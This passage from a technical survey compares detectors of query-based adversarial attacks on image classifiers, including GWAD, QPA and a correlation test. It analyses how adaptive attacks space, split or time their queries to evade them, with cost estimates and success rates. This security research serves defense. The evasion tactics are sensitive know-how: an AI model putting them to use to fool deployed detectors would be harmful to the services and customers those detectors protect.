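Feng and colleagues calculated the added cost at then-typical prices of $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries. Adapting NES to Blacklight on CIFAR-10 cost less than a dollar per adversarial image. The most expensive case was HopSkipJump on ImageNet, at about $18. An attacker also has to tune the method once for each kind of data, which took the researchers about a thousand queries.

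The real cost can be much higher, because the query counts are averages over successful runs only. Half of the HopSkipJump runs on ImageNet failed. If each failed run used all 100,000 queries it was allowed, the attacker sent about 127,600 queries for every success, which would cost $128 to $191. For NES on CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives about 2,550 queries, or less than $4.

An attacker can use fewer queries by giving up sooner. Boundary succeeded in 38 percent of its ImageNet runs, and the successful runs averaged 4,262 queries, so most runs still going after 20,000 had probably stalled. Giving up early helps only if the attacker has many pictures to choose from and doesn't need a particular one misclassified.

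Restarting an attack takes time as well as queries. Twenty-two DazzlePatch runs of 700 queries add up to 15,400 queries, or at most about $23 at 2023 prices. If the defender empties the buffer every day, the attacker would have to wait three weeks in total between runs. AdvQDet estimates that codes for 100 million queries take up 95 GB. A service that receives ten million queries a day could therefore store ten days' worth in that space, which would lengthen the wait to seven months if searching a buffer of that size is practical.

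### When an adaptive attack converges

Together, these experiments suggest four conditions under which an attack still finishes:

1. **Some spacing passes the test and still informs the search.** NES had such a spacing against Blacklight, with 99 percent success on CIFAR-10. OARS found none against AdvQDet, and DazzlePatch found one that was only partly informative. For attackers who see only labels, the range is narrower, as HopSkipJump's 50 percent on ImageNet indicates.

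2. **The attacker can find out which spacing passes.** Visible refusals are the easiest way. When Tsingenopoulos and colleagues hid them, OARS with HopSkipJump fell to 50 percent on CIFAR-10, but an attacker who practiced beforehand still reached 78 percent. Hiding refusals therefore makes this knowledge more expensive without keeping it from a patient attacker.

3. **A refusal carries no lasting penalty.** Blacklight and PIHA let the attacker continue after any number of refusals, and OARS relies on that. Where a flag closes the account, Feng and colleagues note that probing may use up more accounts than it saves, so they ran only the standard attacks against the 2019 detector. None of their four defenses combined a shared buffer with bans. That combination would make every probe that fails cost an account, but it would also ban honest customers over false positives.

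4. **The query budget covers the overhead.** NES needed about 1.7 times its usual number of queries on CIFAR-10, far below the limit of 100,000. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's successful runs took more than twice the median that Li and colleagues had measured without a defense, and half of the runs never succeeded. A service that allowed only 10,000 queries would have stopped most of the others too, while adaptive Square, at 173 queries on average, would hardly have noticed the limit.

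## Judging a run of queries instead of single pairs

Adaptive attackers get past Blacklight and PIHA by spacing their queries just widely enough that no two count as near-duplicates. But the queries still come from one search, which can leave a pattern across the whole run that legitimate traffic lacks. Chen and colleagues described attack queries as a sequence in 2019, though their detector only averaged distances between queries. Three newer detectors look for the pattern. GWAD measures the angles between successive changes in the queries, QPA links similar queries into a graph, and Lee and colleagues' method checks whether the model's scores for similar queries are correlated over time.

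### Six queries that pass every pairwise test

Suppose an attacker sends six queries around one CIFAR-10 image $x$, each at a distance of 1.5 in a random direction:

$$q_i = x + 1.5\,u_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 6,$$

where the $u_i$ have length one. In 3,072 dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular, so any two of the six queries lie about $1.5\sqrt 2 \approx 2.1$ apart. Noise at a distance of 0.87 was enough to get past Blacklight, so none of the fifteen pairs should match.

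The changes from one query to the next are more revealing. The first is $1.5(u_2-u_1)$ and the second is $1.5(u_3-u_2)$. They share the vector $u_2$ with opposite signs, so the cosine of the angle between them is

$$\frac{(u_2-u_1)\cdot(u_3-u_2)}{\|u_2-u_1\|\,\|u_3-u_2\|} \approx \frac{-1}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt2} = -0.5 .$$

Six queries give five changes from one query to the next, and four cosines between consecutive changes. Each cosine averages within about 0.01 of −0.5. The factor of 1.5 cancels in the cosine, so spacing the queries more widely does not affect it.

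Cosines from honest users' pictures have nearly the same average as the attacker's, but they vary much more. The supplement to *Mind the Gap* (2025), the paper that introduced GWAD, gives a mean of −0.494 for CIFAR-10 photographs and a variance of 0.148, or a standard deviation of 0.39. Photographs differ mostly in a few broad features, such as overall brightness, so their cosines scatter widely. Four of the attacker's cosines in a row would nearly always fall within 0.03 of −0.5, but four from photographs would do so only about once in 67,000 tries if they were independent and normally distributed.

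A rule that looks for four such cosines would therefore flag the six queries, even though no pair matches. It would also raise about 150 false alarms a day among ten million honest queries, so a practical detector needs a longer run.

### GWAD: the angle between successive changes

In *Mind the Gap*, Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) built GWAD on these cosines. The defender sorts the last 256 of them into a histogram and passes it to a small neural network, which labels the stream as benign or as one of six known attacks. Apart from the histogram, the defender needs to keep only the last two queries.

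HopSkipJump's cloud produces a peak at −0.5, as in the example. NES sends mirrored pairs, so its changes alternate between $-2\sigma u_j$ and $\sigma(u_j+u_{j+1})$, and the cosine between them is $-1/\sqrt2$, or about −0.707. Neither peak depends on the sampling radius, so wider spacing no longer hides these searches from GWAD. The fourth premise, that wider spacing can't replace close spacing, therefore holds again.

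In CIFAR-10 tests by Park and colleagues, the OARS versions of NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA never succeeded against GWAD, and the OARS version of Square succeeded in 5 percent of runs. Against Blacklight, the same four attacks succeeded in 75 to 98 percent of runs.

GWAD also did well against standard attacks. The researchers checked its output at 500 random points in each attack, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and it recognized an attack at least 99.4 percent of the time. But they let each attack use its whole query budget, even after it had succeeded. This can make any detector look better, because queries get closer together as an attack refines an image that already fools the model. Blacklight flagged 98.8 percent of SurFree's queries on CIFAR-10 in this test, but 7 percent in the tests of QPA, where attacks apparently stopped once they succeeded.

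A histogram of 16 queries was enough to detect all the HopSkipJump samples and 99.4 percent of those from another label-only attack. The longer histogram mainly helps identify which attack is being used. The supplement gives no false-positive rates for short histograms, where chance patterns are most likely.

With the full histogram, GWAD raised fewer false alarms than the pairwise detectors on every kind of honest traffic in the table.

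| Honest traffic | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| Street scenes from a moving car | 2.17% | 1.43% | 0% |
| Infrared footage from aircraft | 16.92% | not applicable | 1.29% |
| Heads in successive film frames | 25.47% | 26.19% | 17.99% |

The result in the last row is still a serious problem, and the way Park and colleagues trained the network may contribute to it. For honest examples, they used random numbers from four normal distributions, chosen to resemble the cosines between unrelated photographs, instead of data from real honest queries.

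Frames from a fixed camera could resemble an attack more closely than the film frames do. If the scene is still, every frame is the same picture plus fresh sensor noise, and the six attack queries were likewise made by adding fresh noise to one picture. Since GWAD ignores the size of the changes, even noise of a fraction of a grey level would produce the same peak at −0.5. The footage from cars and aircraft doesn't test this case.

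GWAD's other weakness is that it depends on the order of the queries. If one unrelated photograph arrives between the third and fourth queries of the example, the five cosines become roughly −0.5, 0, −1, 0 and −0.5, and only two still fit the pattern. In the researchers' own tests, detection stayed at 100 percent with up to 1.5 benign images per attack query, fell to about 80 percent with two, and was practically zero with ten. On a busy service, other customers' queries would disrupt detection without any effort by the attacker. A separate histogram for each account would prevent this, but the attacker could then spread the search over several accounts.

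Park and colleagues therefore added a screening step. The defender reduces each query to a small black-and-white outline of its edges, stores it in 128 bytes, and compares it with those of the last 100 queries. Only queries that resemble a recent one enter the histogram. With ten benign images per attack query, screening restored the detection rate to at least 99.2 percent. In a preliminary test with two parallel searches, sorting queries into separate channels by similarity gave a detection rate of more than 99 percent.

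The screening step still compares queries in pairs, so an attacker might evade it by making queries less alike. A query that resembles no recent one never reaches the histogram, and the researchers report no OARS test of the combined detector. The detector's memory is also short. At ten million queries a day, 100 queries arrive in under a second, and new queries would replace even the largest store they tried, 1,000 queries, in about nine seconds.

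They did test some attacks adapted to GWAD itself. Randomly varying the size of the noise vectors left detection above 99 percent. Shifting the vectors' average evaded detection only when the shift was large, which also made the attacks less successful.

In the independent evaluation by Ali and colleagues, though, an ordinary Square attack passed almost unnoticed, even with the histogram already filled at the start. The geometry suggests a reason. Suppose three successive candidates change separate patches of the same image, and let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the squared lengths of those changes. The cosine is then

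$$-\frac{b}{\sqrt{(a+b)(b+c)}} .$$

The cosine is −0.5 if the three are equal, −0.75 if $b$ is three times as large as the others, and −0.25 if $b$ is a third as large. Square's patches often contain pixels that are already at the chosen limit, so some candidates change the image more than others. The cosines may then vary enough to resemble those of legitimate traffic.

### QPA: linking queries into a graph

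*Query Provenance Analysis* describes a detector that groups queries by resemblance, so unrelated traffic can arrive between them without breaking the pattern. It works in five steps:

1. The defender computes a PIHA code for the new query and finds the most similar stored query. For the grey images of MNIST, the researchers used Blacklight's code instead.
2. If the similarity exceeds a threshold $T$, the defender links the two queries and records the similarity as the weight of the link. Otherwise the new query stands alone.
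3. The defender adds up the weights in each connected group to get its anomaly score.
4. A statistical test for outliers picks out groups whose scores are far above the rest.
5. If such a group has more than 15 queries, a neural network trained on attack and honest graphs examines its shape and weights. The defender refuses queries that belong to a group it classifies as an attack.

The threshold $T$ is the 90th percentile of similarity among about 1,000 honest pictures that the defender loads at the start. This presumably means similarity to each picture's closest match, because in one test 84 percent of honest queries had no link at all. To avoid being linked, an attack query would have to differ from every earlier query about as much as most unrelated photographs differ from their closest match, which is a much stricter requirement than passing PIHA alone.

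The score is a sum because an adaptive attacker can keep every single similarity low. A group of $n$ queries has $n-1$ links, so if their average weight is $w$, its score is

$$(n-1)\,w .$$

Halving $w$ only lets the attacker send about twice as many queries before reaching the same score. If the six queries in the example each shared 30 percent of their code with the nearest earlier one, the score would be 1.5. QPA would not act yet, because the group needs at least ten more queries.

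QPA mainly fixes the first premise, that a similarity test separates attack queries from honest ones. A pairwise test with QPA's threshold would have flagged the 16 percent of honest queries that were linked to another query. QPA avoids nearly all of these false alarms by requiring a large group of linked queries with the right shape. Without the neural network, the average false-positive rate in the HopSkipJump tests rose from zero to 5.3 percent.

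QPA was tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ, with attack queries making up 1 percent of the traffic. Across six standard attacks, its average coverage was 96 percent and its false-positive rate was 0.04 percent. At that rate, a service with ten million honest queries a day would wrongly flag 4,000 of them. QPA needed 20 queries on average to detect an attack, compared with about five for Blacklight and PIHA.

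QPA improved on Blacklight most against attacks with large moves. It flagged 81 to 100 percent of SurFree's queries, whereas Blacklight flagged 3 to 16 percent. On CIFAR-10, however, QPA flagged 89 percent of HopSkipJump's queries, compared with Blacklight's 95 percent.

The next table gives the success rates of OARS attacks against QPA, with 100 images per setting.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CelebA-HQ |
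|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Boundary | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Square | 7% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 10% | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| QEBA | 6% | 18% | 0% | 8% |
| SurFree | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The average is about 4 percent, compared with 78 percent for Blacklight and 88 percent for PIHA. The Blacklight figures exactly match those of Feng and colleagues on the three datasets that the two studies share, so the researchers probably copied them instead of rerunning the attacks on their own images. The difference between the averages is too large for this to matter much.

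One recorded run shows the effect from the six-query example in a full attack. An adaptive NES attack on ImageNet got 97 percent of its queries past Blacklight and succeeded after 3,075 queries. Against QPA, the attack stopped after 614 attempts because it could not find a usable direction, even though no pair of queries in that run reached the pairwise threshold.

QPA's designers attribute the successes of Square and QEBA on CIFAR-10 to images for which these attacks needed ten or fewer queries. QPA does not pass groups of queries that small to its neural network.

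QPA wrongly flagged 0.23 percent of frames from 100 benign videos of people's faces, compared with 32 percent for Blacklight and 24 percent for PIHA. Its designers explain that changes in angle and lighting split benign frames into several scattered clusters, while attack queries form one dense cluster. The pattern of links between similar queries may also help separate video from attacks. Video frames tend to form a chain because each resembles the one before, whereas a gradient estimate forms a star by surrounding one image with many others. Frames from a fixed camera could also form a dense cluster, and the test on face videos provides little evidence about that case.

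The defense could also refuse honest customers' queries because of someone else's attack. If an attacker starts from a popular news photograph, other people who upload it may join the flagged group.

The researchers also mixed the first 200 queries of four attacks into benign traffic. QPA caught 97 percent of the attack queries when all four attacks started from the same image and 94 percent when they started from different ones. The false-positive rate rose only to 0.06 and 0.07 percent, respectively. Running several attacks at once therefore did little to hide them, at least when attack queries made up 1 percent of the traffic.

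In the OARS tests, the attacker could see every decision QPA made, but OARS was not designed to break up a graph. QPA's designers considered two more specific evasions, waiting for the graph to be emptied and taking larger steps, but argued against both without testing either on QPA. Ali and colleagues had more success with Square in their independent tests, and DazzlePatch also lowered QPA's detection rate.

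### Correlation among the model's outputs

Lee and colleagues use a similarity test like Blacklight's, but its brightness bins are 80 levels wide instead of 50, and it rounds pixel values up or down partly at random. The defender stores the sampled windows in compact tables, groups similar queries, and keeps the scores for each group.

Once a group has 15 queries, the defender takes the class that the model predicted for the first one and lists the probability of that class for each query in order of arrival. The Ljung–Box test, a standard test for correlation over time, then computes

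$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat\rho_k^{\,2}}{n-k},$$

where $n$ is the number of queries, $\hat\rho_k$ is the correlation between scores $k$ places apart, and $h$ is the largest gap considered. The defender flags the group if independent scores would produce such a large $Q$ less than 2.5 percent of the time.

An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the probability the model assigns to the original class tends to drift. Lee and colleagues expect no such drift in groups of honest queries, even if the pictures look alike. Checking for drift also works against attackers who see only labels, because the defender has the scores even when the service doesn't return them.

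Like QPA, this method repairs the first premise, letting the defender use a wider detection radius without refusing every camera still. The Ljung–Box test has a known error rate and should flag about 2.5 percent of groups whose scores are truly independent. In experiments, it flagged 2 percent of sequences of 15 benign images and caught every attack sequence.

Depending on the attack, the full method caught 98 to 100 percent of attack queries mixed in with photographs and camera stills. The false-positive rate averaged zero on CIFAR-10 and 6 percent on ImageNet, where the researchers attribute the false positives to pictures with overlapping backgrounds. Detection took about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet.

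The camera stills were an easier test than live video because the researchers shuffled them before mixing them in, which removed any correlation over time. In a separate test on successive stills in their original order, the method raised no false alarms in 100 sequences. But if someone walks slowly across a room, the model's scores should change gradually from frame to frame, and the Ljung–Box test can't distinguish this from an attacker's progress. The false-positive rate on video therefore depends on how quickly the scene changes between frames.

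Some attack queries probably also lack the correlation. Within one HopSkipJump cloud, the center stays fixed and the directions are random, so the scores vary independently. The tests used only the first 50 queries of each attack, which for HopSkipJump include the initial halving, when the scores change sharply. Most later queries belong to clouds, so detection might be weaker if the defender emptied the store mid-attack.

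Lee and colleagues tested OARS against the similarity test alone, with 20 images from each dataset and up to 50,000 queries per attack. Neither HopSkipJump nor the Boundary attack succeeded. Passing the test required noise of 8.1 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and 8.8 on ImageNet, about twice what Blacklight required.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. On CIFAR-10, noise of 8.1 grey levels is a distance of about 1.8, well within the perturbation budget of 2.8 that Feng and colleagues allowed. The same two attacks also failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 in these tests, although both usually succeeded when Feng and colleagues ran them. The attacks were evidently weaker here or had a harder task, so their failure against the new method is little evidence that it works. The researchers report no test of an attacker who tries to hide the correlation, and the evaluation by Ali and colleagues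 doesn't cover this detector.

### Answers before the first flag

None of these detectors fully satisfies the second premise, that a flagged query gives the attacker nothing usable. When Blacklight refuses a query, the attacker learns that a certain distance between queries is too short, and this stays true for later queries. With QPA, the same distance may pass on the fifth query and fail on the twentieth, because the decision depends on the whole group. OARS then gets inconsistent answers when it searches for a safe distance, which may be why it often finds none. But the attacker still learns from a refusal roughly how many related queries the service will answer.

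The attacker also keeps all the answers received before detection. There are more of these than with a pairwise test, because a pattern takes time to form. Fu and colleagues note that detectors based on past queries push attackers to use fewer queries, even if each attack then takes longer. An attack that needs only a dozen answers can finish before a pattern forms.

The number of queries answered before detection matters more if the defender regularly empties the store. QPA discards its graphs every 24 hours. Its designers divide the average length of an undefended attack, 6,721 queries, by the 20 queries QPA answers before detecting an attack, and conclude that an attacker who stops before detection each day would need 333 days. But MNIST, where attacks took longest, accounts for more than half of the queries behind that average, and the same division gives very different results for individual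 attacks.

| Attack | Queries without a defense | Queries before detection | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree on CIFAR-10 | 167 | 45.2 | 4 |
| Square on ImageNet | 346 | 17.8 | 19 |
| SurFree on ImageNet | 645 | 18.4 | 35 |
| HopSkipJump on ImageNet | 13,237 | 17.7 | 748 |

The defender could keep the graphs for longer. Storage grows only in proportion to the number of queries, because each new query adds at most one link. If QPA discarded its graphs every 30 days, SurFree would need nearly four months on CIFAR-10 instead of four days. But groups of honest queries would also grow, and the published false-positive rates don't measure how often a popular picture uploaded repeatedly over a month would be mistaken for an attack.
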